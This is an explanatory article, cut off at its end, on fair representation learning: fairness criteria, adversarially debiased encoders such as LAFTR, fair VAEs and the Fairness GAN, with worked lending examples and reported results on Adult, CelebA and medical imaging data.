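# Fairness GANs and fair variational autoencoders: how they work and whether their fairness survives distribution shift

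## Fair representations and the measures of fairness

A fair representation is a re-encoding of data about people that keeps what a model needs for useful predictions and drops whatever would reveal a person's sex, race, age band or other group membership. The idea belongs to algorithmic fairness, a field that developed as lenders, insurers, hospitals and universities began to rely on predictions learned from past records, which reflect past discrimination. Since 2015, researchers have used two kinds of neural network, the generative adversarial network (GAN) and the variational autoencoder (VAE), to build fair representations and artificial datasets meant to serve the same purpose.

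X stands for a person's features, such as the answers on a loan form or the pixels of a photograph. A is the sensitive attribute, the group membership that should not disadvantage anyone; most papers give it two values, 0 and 1. Y is the label, the outcome in the data, and Y = 1 is the favourable outcome, such as a borrower repaying a loan. An encoder is a function that turns X into a list of numbers Z, the representation. A classifier then turns Z into Ŷ, a prediction of Y.

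Deleting A from X does not solve the problem, because other features can still reveal A. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call these features "redundant encodings" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

### Three criteria

Under demographic parity, each group receives the favourable prediction equally often:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Hardt and colleagues repeat two objections to parity that the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and others had already raised. First, a lender can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, which happens easily when it has little data on the second group. Second, groups may differ in their base rate, the share of people with Y = 1. Even a perfect predictor then violates parity, because Ŷ = Y reproduces the difference.

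Their alternative, equalized odds, compares only people with the same label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

With y = 1 the two sides are true positive rates, and with y = 0 they are false positive rates. Equality of opportunity keeps the first half and drops the second:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

In lending, equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. It sets no condition on people who would default. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) treat Y = 0 as the advantaged outcome in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, so readers have to swap the labels before comparing their equal-opportunity figures with those in other papers.

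The criteria can diverge widely. For example, a hypothetical bank has 100 applicants in each group, and 60 in group 0 and 30 in group 1 would repay.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, bank approves (true positives) | 48 | 21 |
| Would repay, bank refuses (false negatives) | 12 | 9 |
| Would default, bank approves (false positives) | 8 | 7 |
| Would default, bank refuses (true negatives) | 32 | 63 |

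The bank approves 56 of 100 people in group 0 and 28 of 100 in group 1, so the demographic parity gap is 28 percentage points. Among people who would repay, it approves 48 of 60 (80%) and 21 of 30 (70%). Equality of opportunity depends only on this 10-point gap in true positive rates. Among people who would default, the bank approves 8 of 40 (20%) and 7 of 70 (10%), a 10-point gap in false positive rates. Equalized odds requires the gaps in true positive and false positive rates to both be zero. Madras and colleagues add these two gaps, which would give 20 points here.

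Suppose the bank now approves three more of the good borrowers in group 1. Both true positive rates are then 80%, so equality of opportunity holds, although the approval rates still differ by 25 points. If the bank also approves seven more of group 1's defaulters, equalized odds holds too, but the approval rates are still 56% and 38%. Starting from the original table, the bank could instead reach parity in approval rates by approving 28 more of group 1's defaulters. The true positive rates would be as unequal as before, and the false positive rates would be 20% and 50%, which is the careless lending that Dwork and Hardt had in mind.

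Anyone can check all three criteria from the eight counts in the table. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious because they use only the joint distribution of Y, A and Ŷ. An outsider can therefore audit a model whose workings are secret, but no oblivious test can distinguish between different causes that produce the same eight counts. Equalized odds and equality of opportunity also treat Y as correct. If the label is itself a prejudiced judgment, equal true positive rates mean that the model agrees with the prejudiced positive labels at the same rate in both groups.

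### Cleaning the representation instead of the classifier

Hardt and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the existing model's output, for instance by giving each group its own cut-off score. This takes little computation and no retraining. However, it requires knowing A for every person when the decision is made, as well as data on the particular Y, and the adjustment must be repeated for each new predictor.

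A data owner often cannot do that. Madras and colleagues describe online advertising, where one firm sells data to a "prediction vendor", which sells predictions to advertisers. The owner does not know what the vendor will predict, and the vendor may care only about accuracy or may set out to discriminate. If Z carries no information about A, neither kind of vendor can treat the groups differently using Z alone. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) also aims for a single representation that ensures fairness across downstream tasks and models. This protection is lost once a vendor can match Z against another file that contains A.

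*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of changing the representation to meet a fairness criterion back to *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013). Dwork, a co-author of the 2013 paper, had earlier sketched a scheme in which an impartial party maps people to an intermediate representation and vendors build any classifiers they like on it. That scheme required an existing measure of how similar two people are, and it included no procedure for people outside the original dataset. Zemel and colleagues set out to learn the mapping from data.

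Their method is a form of clustering. It places K points, called prototypes, in the same space as the people's features, and gives each person x a probability of belonging to each prototype, higher for the nearer ones:

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ)),

where vₖ is the k-th prototype and d is a distance in which each feature has its own learned weight. Training moves the prototypes so as to minimise a weighted sum of three terms. The parity term takes the average probability of each prototype in the two groups and adds up the absolute differences. The reconstruction term is the squared error from rebuilding a person's features out of the prototypes, and the prediction term is the error in predicting Y. The stated aim was to encode each person as well as possible while "removing any information about membership with respect to the protected subgroup".

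The predicted score is a weighted average over prototypes, so two groups with the same average probability for each prototype must get the same average score. This is slightly weaker than demographic parity for yes-or-no decisions, because two groups can have the same average score but different shares of people above a cut-off.

On test data from Adult, an income dataset, the largest difference between the sexes in the average probability of any prototype was 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues concluded that the representation had "essentially forgotten" the sensitive attribute, though they used a linear predictor to search for leftover information. They also tested whether the representation could serve users whose tasks were not known in advance. They trained it with income as the label and age removed from the features, then used it to predict age. Compared with a linear predictor on the raw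 features, accuracy fell by less than 7%, while the gap between the sexes in positive predictions fell by more than 97%. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one additional task on one dataset. The method remains a standard baseline. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares against it and observes that existing approaches typically need a separate fit for each downstream task, so a single representation that serves every user is still largely a goal.

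### What an invariant representation guarantees

Later researchers replaced the prototypes with neural networks and expressed the goal as statistical independence, written ⊥. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*. Under marginal invariance, Z has the same distribution in every group (Z ⊥ A). Under class-conditional invariance, Z has the same distribution in every group among people with the same label (Z ⊥ A | Y).

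Each version implies one of the fairness criteria, provided that the predictor sees only Z, so that Ŷ = h(Z) for some fixed function h:

- If Z ⊥ A, then P(h(Z) = 1 | A = a) = P(h(Z) = 1) for every a, which is demographic parity.
- If Z ⊥ A | Y, then P(h(Z) = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(h(Z) = 1 | Y = y) for every a and y, which is equalized odds.

Equality of opportunity applies only to people with the favourable label (y = 1), so it holds if Z has the same distribution across groups among those people.

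The proofs place no restriction on h, so the guarantee also covers classifiers that have not been built yet. The converse does not hold, because one classifier may satisfy demographic parity only because it does not use the parts of Z that reveal A, and the next classifier may use them. *FairNVT* (2026) therefore separates prediction-level from representation-level fairness and acknowledges that exact independence is generally unachievable.

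Even approximate independence limits the demographic parity gap. Madras and colleagues note that the gap of any classifier on Z is at most the statistical distance between the two groups' distributions of Z, which is the largest difference between the groups in how often any yes-or-no test on Z comes out positive. If that distance is 0.05, no classifier that sees only Z can have a parity gap above 5 percentage points.

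When base rates differ, Z cannot satisfy both kinds of invariance and still help predict the label. In the bank example, if Z is class-conditionally invariant, the codes of group 0 are a mixture of 60% "repayer" codes and 40% "defaulter" codes, while those of group 1 are 30% and 70%. The two mixtures differ unless Z is useless for predicting repayment. Marginal invariance removes that difference but reduces accuracy. It is still the usual target, and *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) defines fair representation learning by it. A method that succeeds in removing A from Z therefore ensures demographic parity but does not guarantee equality of opportunity.

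Class-conditional invariance is defined for a particular Y, so the data owner has to know the task and have labels for it. A representation that is class-conditionally invariant for loan repayment does not guarantee fairness in predicting illness. The argument from unknown users therefore supports marginal invariance, and with it the criterion that Hardt and colleagues criticized. Both guarantees apply only to the population in which the independence holds, so they can fail under distribution shift, when the population in which people use the model differs from the training population.

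### GANs and VAEs

A GAN produces artificial data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks side by side. The generator G turns random noise ε into a synthetic example, such as a picture of a face. The discriminator D takes in real and synthetic examples and outputs the probability that an example is real. Training adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, the same quantity:

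V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(ε)))],

where the first average runs over real examples x and the second over noise. In practice one alternates between updates of D and updates of G. For a fixed generator the best discriminator is D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)), where p is the distribution of the real data and g that of the synthetic data. With networks of unlimited capacity the optimum has g = p and D = 1/2 everywhere, so the synthetic data are statistically identical to the real ones. Actual training falls short of this, and if G changes too much between updates of D, it can collapse into producing nearly the same output again and again. For fairness, though, the ideal is itself the trouble: a generator that copies the data perfectly also copies whatever link between A and Y the data contain. A fair GAN needs something extra in its objective.

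A VAE, by contrast, yields a representation. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, pair an encoder with a decoder. For each example x the encoder computes a distribution over codes, q(z | x), usually a Gaussian with a mean μ and a spread σ. The decoder, p(x | z), turns a code z from that distribution back into an example. There is also a prior p(z), typically a standard Gaussian, which is the distribution of codes that the model assumes before it has any data. The probability of x under the model would require a sum over all possible codes, which is intractable, so training maximises a quantity that never exceeds its logarithm, the evidence lower bound:

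log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

with the average taken over codes z from q(z | x). The first term on the right rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and it penalises codes that stray from the prior. To make the random draw compatible with gradient-based training, Kingma and Welling write it as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Nothing in the bound refers to A. If a person's sex helps the decoder to rebuild a face, the reconstruction term favours keeping it in the code. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, changed the model so that the code no longer has to carry A.

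### Adult and CelebA

Two datasets recur in the experiments. The first is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), which holds 14 features for each of 48,842 people from 1994 US census data. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Zemel and colleagues took sex as the sensitive attribute and Louizos and colleagues took age, so results on Adult are not always comparable. The threshold also leaves few women with Y = 1. According to Ding and colleagues, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994 but the 89th among women. True positive rates for women are therefore estimated from few people, and the confidence intervals around any equality-of-opportunity gap are wide. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with other thresholds, both the size of the gaps and the accuracy lost in closing them changed substantially.

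The other is CelebA, which Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. It contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Fairness researchers commonly take "Male" as A and "Attractive" as Y. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reports very different base rates in the training set, where 67.91% of the images with Male = 0 have the label "Attractive", against 27.93% of those with Male = 1. Park and He (2026) stress in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* that both labels are outside judgments of a person's appearance, and that "Male" does not record how anyone identifies. *Fairness GAN* (2018) repeats a description of the annotators as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30 from mainland China. The paper treats their judgments of attractiveness as an allocative decision, like hiring. Equality of opportunity on CelebA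 means that, among the faces these annotators found attractive, the model predicts "Attractive" equally often for women and for men.

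## Auxiliary classifiers that predict the sensitive attribute

Most fair GANs and many fair VAEs rely on an auxiliary classifier, an extra network trained alongside the main model to predict an attribute or label. Image generators commonly use the classifier's errors to adjust the main model so that the prediction becomes easier. Fairness methods mostly use the errors to adjust the main model so that the classifier fails to predict the sensitive attribute A, and the classifier is then called an adversary.

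### The auxiliary classifier GAN

An ordinary GAN gives its user no control over what it draws. Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, gave the generator a class label c along with the random noise, so that a user can request a goldfinch or a daisy. The discriminator of their auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN) has two outputs: the probability that an image is real, and a probability for each class. Two quantities drive the training:

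L_S = E[log P(real | real image)] + E[log P(synthetic | synthetic image)],

L_C = E[log P(c | real image)] + E[log P(c | synthetic image)].

L_S is the ordinary GAN objective, which is high when the discriminator can tell real samples from generated ones. L_C is high when the discriminator identifies the class. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise L_S + L_C and the generator to raise L_C − L_S, so both are trained to raise L_C, but the generator is trained to lower L_S while the discriminator is trained to raise it.

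The drawback of this cooperation is that L_C rewards images that look unmistakably like their class, even if real members of the class are less distinct. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN*, trace this to the generator's classification loss, which is the sum of a divergence that should be small and the entropy of the label given the image. The entropy measures how ambiguous the generated images are, so lowering the loss also teaches the generator to avoid borderline cases. Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the generated images, taken together, have the same distribution as the real ones. Hou, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier*, derive the same entropy term and show that it pushes samples away from the boundary between classes.

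Gong and colleagues demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits. One class contained equal numbers of ones and zeros, and the other equal numbers of twos and zeros, so zeros made up half of the data but gave no clue to the class. As the weight on the classification loss rose, AC-GAN generated fewer zeros. Gong and colleagues added a second auxiliary classifier that learns only from generated images, and trained the generator against it. This kept the proportions close to the true ones. Hou and colleagues instead use a single classifier that must also tell real images from generated ones. Odena and colleagues' own measurements had already suggested a loss of variety. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of real images from the same class averaged 0.05 and pairs of AC-GAN images 0.18.

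For fairness, it matters which people an AC-GAN leaves out. If c is a person's sex, the model will tend to omit faces that a classifier cannot confidently label male or female. The Fairness GAN is a modified AC-GAN, so this fault is directly relevant to it.

### Reversing the sign

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the opposite arrangement to fair representations. Their model has four neural networks. An encoder turns X into Z, a decoder rebuilds X from Z, a predictor estimates Y from Z, and an adversary estimates A from Z. They share one loss:

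L = α · (reconstruction error) + β · (adversary's score) + γ · (prediction error),

where α, β and γ are weights that the researcher chooses. If a(Z) is the adversary's estimate of the probability that A = 1, its score is

E[A log a(Z) + (1 − A) log(1 − a(Z))].

The score is 0 for a perfect adversary. For one that can only guess between two groups of equal size, it is log ½, or about −0.69. Training proceeds in rounds:

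1. Draw a random batch of people, with X, Y and A for each.
2. Compute Z with the encoder, and then the outputs of the decoder, the predictor and the adversary.
3. Compute the three terms and add them up to get L.
4. Keep the other networks fixed and change the adversary's weights by a small step that raises L. Only the adversary's score depends on these weights, so the adversary becomes better at predicting A.
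5. Draw a new batch and repeat steps 2 and 3. Then keep the adversary fixed and change the other networks' weights by a small step that lowers L. The new codes make Y easier to predict and A harder.

The paper's pseudo-code mixes up the symbols for the two sets of weights in its update lines, so anyone implementing the method should follow the prose description instead.

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary merges steps 4 and 5. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced it in 2015 to adapt models to new kinds of data. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) describes the layer as passing Z on unchanged when the network computes its outputs, and multiplying the error signal by −λ when it travels back. The same update therefore changes the adversary's weights to reduce its error and the encoder's weights to increase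 it. A larger λ puts more pressure on the encoder. The design is still in common use. For example, *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies it to hiring scores, with one output for the score and another, whose gradient is reversed, for gender.

Both versions need a balance between the networks. Edwards and Storkey observe that an adversary that is too good gives the encoder only weak gradients, while an adversary that is too poor gives it uninformative gradients. They found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and to pause the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%.

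Edwards and Storkey tested the method on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute A, and on about 100,000 US hospital records of diabetes patients, where the task was to predict readmission and A was whether the patient was Caucasian. They scored each model by its accuracy minus t times its demographic parity gap, for t from 0 to 3. On both datasets, their method beat the prototype clustering of Zemel and colleagues at every t. The advantage was statistically significant for most values of t on Adult and for values up to about 2 on the hospital data. Each comparison used only five random splits, and they measured no fairness criterion other than demographic parity.

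### How the adversary's input determines the criterion

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, pointed out that the adversary's training data determines the fairness criterion. If the adversary learns from people with either label, training removes information about A for everyone, which leads to demographic parity. If it learns only from people with Y = 1, the encoder may still record A for everyone else, which leads to equality of opportunity. Giving the adversary Y as an additional input leads to equalized odds.

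| Input to the adversary | People in its training data | What holds if no adversary can beat guessing | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Everyone | Z ⊥ A | Demographic parity |
| Z and Y | Everyone | Z ⊥ A given Y | Equalized odds |
| Z | Only people with Y = 1 | Z ⊥ A given Y = 1 | Equality of opportunity |

The bank example shows why access to Y matters. Of 100 applicants in each group, 60 in group 0 and 30 in group 1 would repay. Suppose that Z records only whether a person would repay. An adversary that receives only Z can guess group 0 for every repayer and group 1 for every defaulter, and be right about 60 + 70 of the 200 people, or 65%. Training therefore pushes the encoder to blur the difference between repayers and defaulters, which is what the bank needs to know. An adversary that also receives Y can reach 65% from Y alone. Z adds nothing, so training doesn't push the encoder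 to change it.

Beutel and colleagues tested the idea on Adult, with sex as A. Without an adversary, the model was 82.3% accurate, with a gap of 19.1 percentage points in positive predictions and 5.9 points in true positive rates. As the theory predicts, an adversary trained only on high earners did most to reduce the gap in true positive rates, and one trained only on low earners did most to reduce the gap in true negative rates. Training the adversary on just 500 examples, 1.5% of the training set, had a significant effect in most cases. The mix of men and women mattered more than the amount of data. With equal numbers of each, the adversary improved fairness much more, and more consistently from run to run, than with the dataset's natural proportions, though accuracy also fell further. Balancing the data matters most for equality of opportunity, because only 15% of the high earners in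 Adult are women, so a random sample of high earners has nearly six men for every woman.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, make the same three choices but attach the adversary to the model's output instead of Z. For demographic parity, the adversary receives Ŷ as a probability rather than a yes-or-no decision. For equalized odds it receives Ŷ and Y, and for equality of opportunity it learns only from people with Y = 1. They also change the update rule. They take the step that would improve the predictions, subtract the part that affects the adversary's loss, and then add a step that increases that loss. Without the subtraction, an improvement in the predictions could also help the adversary.

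A small simulation in their paper shows how the adversary changes a model that takes A as an input. The only other input is a noisy measurement u, which tends to be higher in group 1. Ordinary training gave A and u each a weight of 0.7. With the adversary, u had a weight of 0.6 and A a weight of −0.6, so the model used A to cancel the group difference in u, which it could not have done if A had been removed from the inputs.

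On Adult, Zhang and colleagues aimed for equalized odds between the sexes, and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The gap in true positive rates shrank from 8.2 points to 1.1, so the model came close to equality of opportunity. But the gap shrank almost entirely because the rate for men fell. The model correctly identified 222 fewer high-earning men and only 2 more high-earning women. It also wrongly labelled 313 women as high earners, up from 120. Neither of the remaining gaps is statistically significant, although the test set has just 590 high-earning women (Y = 1).

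Zhang and colleagues prove that the adversary gains no advantage from Ŷ if training converges and the loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. They acknowledge that most neural networks do not meet these conditions. Their first attempts on the Adult dataset got stuck, often nearer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, until they gradually raised the weight on the adversary during training.

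An adversary on the output protects only the predictor it was trained with. Madras and colleagues show that an optimal adversary of this kind amounts to adding that predictor's fairness gap to the loss as a penalty. An adversary on Z can constrain every classifier later built on Z. Some recent work on single predictors also places the adversary on an inner layer. *FairITR* (2026), which learns rules for choosing each patient's medical treatment, does so because a hidden layer offers more room to remove sensitive information while keeping what the decision requires. At the global optimum of the adversarial training, the treatment decisions are independent of A.

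### A limit on the unfairness of any later classifier

Madras and colleagues call their method LAFTR, for Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations. It has the same four networks as Edwards and Storkey's model but a different score for the adversary. If a(Z) is now the adversary's guess, 0 or 1, the score for demographic parity is

s(a) = P(a(Z) = 0 | A = 0) + P(a(Z) = 1 | A = 1) − 1.

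A perfect adversary scores 1, and one that always guesses the same group scores 0. The best possible score equals the statistical distance between the groups' distributions of Z, so it limits the parity gap of every classifier on Z. A short proof shows this directly. Let h be any such classifier, and suppose that it favours group 0, with a gap of

δ = P(h(Z) = 1 | A = 0) − P(h(Z) = 1 | A = 1).

Turn h into an adversary that guesses group 0 whenever h gives a favourable prediction and group 1 otherwise, so that a(Z) = 1 − h(Z). Its score is

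s(a) = P(h(Z) = 1 | A = 0) + P(h(Z) = 0 | A = 1) − 1 = δ.

If h favours group 1, setting a(Z) = h(Z) gives the same result. Every classifier with a gap of δ therefore yields an adversary that scores δ, so no classifier on Z can have a larger gap than the best adversary's score. The bank in the example approved 56% of group 0 and refused 72% of group 1. An adversary that predicted group 0 for approved applicants and group 1 for refused ones would score 0.56 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.28, which equals the parity gap.

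For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y, and its score is the sum of one such expression for each label. The adversary can output either h or its reverse for each label separately, so its best score is at least the gap in true positive rates plus the gap in false positive rates. For equality of opportunity, the score includes only the expression for the favourable label.

The limit applies to the best possible adversary, but training may find a weaker one. Suppose the trained adversary scores 0.05, while a larger or better-trained network could score 0.30 on the same Z. A vendor who builds the better network can approve everyone it assigns to group 0 and refuse everyone else, which produces a parity gap of 30 points. A low score during training can therefore mean either that Z contains little about A or that the adversary is weak. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using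 Dampening and Stacking* (2022) gives the same warning and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that removal of sensitive attributes in speech technology is often incomplete, and that newly trained classifiers can still recover them.

An adversary can also be weak because it optimises the wrong quantity. Madras and colleagues give an example in which Z is a single bit and 95% of people belong to group 0:

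| | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 92% | 3% |
| Z = 1 | 3% | 2% |

Edwards and Storkey trained their adversary with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. In this example, an adversary that minimises cross-entropy assigns a 3% probability of belonging to group 1 when Z = 0 and 40% when Z = 1. Both are below one half, so it always predicts group 0 and its score is 0. Yet guessing A = Z scores 0.92/0.95 + 0.02/0.05 − 1, or about 0.37, so a classifier on Z could have a parity gap of about 37 points. LAFTR avoids this problem by averaging the adversary's errors within each group before adding them. The example somewhat overstates the weakness of cross-entropy, because the two probabilities still differ and so give the encoder something to correct. But it fits Beutel and colleagues' finding that the adversary works better with equal numbers from each group.

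### LAFTR on Adult and on health records

To test LAFTR, Madras and colleagues froze the trained encoder and fitted a new classifier to its output with no fairness term, as a user indifferent to fairness would. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute, each version of the adversary tended to give the best trade-off between accuracy and the fairness criterion it was designed for when the fairness gaps were small. Results elsewhere were uneven, which the researchers attributed to unstable training.

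They published these results as curves, but *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) gives numbers for LAFTR on the same dataset. The gaps below are in percentage points. LAFTR's equalized-odds gap is the sum of the gaps for the two labels, so the last column is the second minus the third.

| Criterion used in training | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Gap among people with Y = 0 | Gap among people with Y = 1 |
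|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 2.9 | 24.4 | 2.7 | 21.7 |
| Equalized odds | 12.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| LAFTR's equal opportunity (Y = 0) | 9.8 | 15.4 | 2.2 | 13.2 |

In the usual coding of Adult, Y = 1 means a high income, and the last column is the gap in true positive rates. The model closest to demographic parity was therefore the furthest from equality of opportunity, with a gap of about 22 points. LAFTR's equal-opportunity version did little better, with a gap of 13 points, because it equalises error rates among people with Y = 0.

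Madras and colleagues' other main experiment tested whether fairness carries over to new prediction tasks. They used insurance claims and medical records from more than 60,000 patients, and A was whether a patient was over 70. They trained the encoder with an equalized-odds adversary, where Y was whether a patient's Charlson index, a measure of the risk of death, was above zero. During this training they dropped the predictor and relied on the decoder to preserve useful information, because otherwise the adversary would have removed everything irrelevant to the original label. They then froze the encoder and used it for ten new tasks, each predicting whether a patient had made an insurance claim for a particular group of conditions.

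LAFTR gave the smallest equalized-odds gap on seven of the ten tasks. Its gap averaged 15.8 points over all ten, compared with 23.2 for a representation from a network with an ordinary fairness penalty, 24.9 for one from a network with an adversary on its output, and 26.1 for a model trained directly on the raw data. These results support placing the adversary on Z. LAFTR lost only slightly more accuracy than the other representations, but its gaps were still large on some tasks, reaching 43.9 points on one.

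No theorem guarantees this transfer, because class-conditional invariance applies only to the label used in training, here the Charlson index. A newly trained classifier could also predict the age group from Z with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group. This small gap is weak evidence that Z contains little information about age, because accuracy is a poor measure when one group is much larger, as the single-bit example shows. The experiment changed only the labels and took the patients for every task from the same dataset, so the results do not show how LAFTR would perform under distribution shift.

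### Adversaries in vision-language models

Researchers now apply the same technique to much larger models, especially in medicine. Many of these build on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its description receive similar codes. Such a model can diagnose disease from an image without further training by comparing the image with short descriptions of each disease, which is called zero-shot classification.

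*AdFair-CLIP* (Yi, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of this kind on chest X-rays and their radiology reports. The adversary predicts the patient's race or sex from the image and text features together, with extra weight on smaller groups. In zero-shot tests, the parity gap between racial groups was 1.9 points, compared with 4.8 under ordinary CLIP training. The equalized-odds gap, here the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rates, fell from 15.8 points to 6.0, and accuracy rose from 57.8% to 60.9%. The improvements for sex were smaller.

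These gains call for some caution, partly because the test set has only 450 images, 90 for each of five diseases. An even split would leave about 30 images per disease for each of the three racial groups, so a single image could move a true positive rate by about three percentage points. The adversary also does not receive the diagnosis, so it is trained toward demographic parity, and the improvement in equalized odds is a by-product. Yi and colleagues balanced the test set by race and sex. If that balance holds within each disease, the groups have equal base rates and the two criteria no longer conflict, but hospital populations are rarely balanced this way. Yi and colleagues also do not report testing whether a newly trained classifier could still recover race from the features.

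In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) tried to remove race, gender, ethnicity and language at once from a model that detects glaucoma in retinal images. Their adversary has a shared body and a separate output for each attribute. They combined it with a penalty on the statistical dependence between image features and group membership, and with training on clinical notes in which a language model had deleted or randomised the patient's demographic details. They also trained versions with parts of the method removed, which shows what the adversary contributes. The gaps below are zero-shot averages over the four attributes, in percentage points. AUC is the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a patient with glaucoma above one without.

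| Model | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 7.1 | 10.5 | 68.4 |
| Adversary only | 8.6 | 13.6 | 70.3 |
| Everything except the adversary | 6.4 | 10.3 | 73.9 |
| Full model | 5.1 | 8.7 | 74.0 |

The adversary helped when the other two parts were present, but on its own it left the model less fair than ordinary CLIP. Its weight in the loss also needed precise tuning. Halving or doubling the best value raised the average parity gap from 5.1 points to more than 9, which is worse than having no adversary. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, which often differed by several points, so the ranking of the weaker versions is uncertain.

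Elhabebe and colleagues also tested the frozen image encoder on 1,158 photographs from Egypt, taken with a different type of camera, after fitting a new linear classifier to them. Of the six models they compared, the full model had the smallest gaps for both gender and age, although age had not been among the adversary's targets. However, its AUC was lower than that of ordinary CLIP (71.7 against 75.1).

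In medicine, it is also unclear whether the adversary should be able to predict a patient's group, because a disease may really look different, or be more common, in one group. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that gradient reversal treats all information about the group as undesirable, whether it is a misleading shortcut or a legitimate clinical signal.

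## The Fairness GAN: generating a fairer dataset

Prasanna Sattigeri, Samuel Hoffman and colleagues at IBM Research used an adversary to train a generator of artificial data in *Fairness GAN*, posted in May 2018. They train a GAN on images with recorded outcomes, such as faces paired with hiring decisions. The GAN then produces an artificial dataset that resembles the original, but in which the outcome should depend less on the sensitive attribute A. The owner could release this dataset instead of the original, and anyone could train an ordinary classifier on it. To the team's knowledge, this was the first use of GANs for algorithmic fairness. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2018) proposed a related generator in *FairGAN* a few days later.

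People can inspect generated images, whereas a list of numbers Z means little to them. The classifier also does not need A when it makes a decision, unlike the group-specific cut-offs of Hardt and colleagues. But the approach loses the guarantee that an invariant representation provides, because new photographs do not pass through the Fairness GAN as they would through an encoder. A classifier trained on generated data in which outcome and group are perfectly independent can still favour one group among real faces, because real faces are distributed differently.

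### Four outputs of the discriminator

The generator takes a requested group a and random noise ε, and produces an image X̃ together with an outcome Ỹ:

(X̃, Ỹ) = G(a, ε).

Sattigeri and colleagues based the model on the AC-GAN, but gave the discriminator four outputs instead of two.

| The discriminator estimates | It learns this from | Training pushes the generator to make the estimate |
|---|---|---|
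| Whether an image and its outcome, taken together, are real | Real and generated pairs | Wrong |
| Whether an image alone is real | Real and generated images | Wrong |
| A, from the image | Real images | Right |
| A, from the outcome | Real outcomes | Wrong |

Each estimate has one loss term for real data (R) and one for synthetic data (S):

- J_R = E[log P(real | X, Y)] and J_S = E[log P(synthetic | X̃, Ỹ)]
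- I_R = E[log P(real | X)] and I_S = E[log P(synthetic | X̃)]
- C_R = E[log P(A = a | X)] and C_S = E[log P(A = a | X̃)]
- F_R = E[log P(A = a | Y)] and F_S = E[log P(A = a | Ỹ)]

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise

J_R + J_S + I_R + I_S + C_R + F_R,

and the generator to lower

J_S + I_S − C_S + F_S.

The J and I terms are the usual adversarial GAN terms for distinguishing real data from synthetic. The team's code replaces their logarithms with a hinge loss, which makes training more stable. The C terms come from the AC-GAN and may share its tendency to leave out ambiguous cases. The F terms are new and penalise outcomes that reveal the group.

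Two of these aims conflict. In CelebA, a face usually reveals A, and the label "Attractive" is strongly related to A, so a generator that exactly reproduced the real combinations of face and outcome would also reproduce that relation. J_S pushes the generator toward the real combinations, while F_S pushes it away from them. The published objective weights all its terms equally, so it has no setting for favoring fairness or realism.

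### What the fairness term rewards

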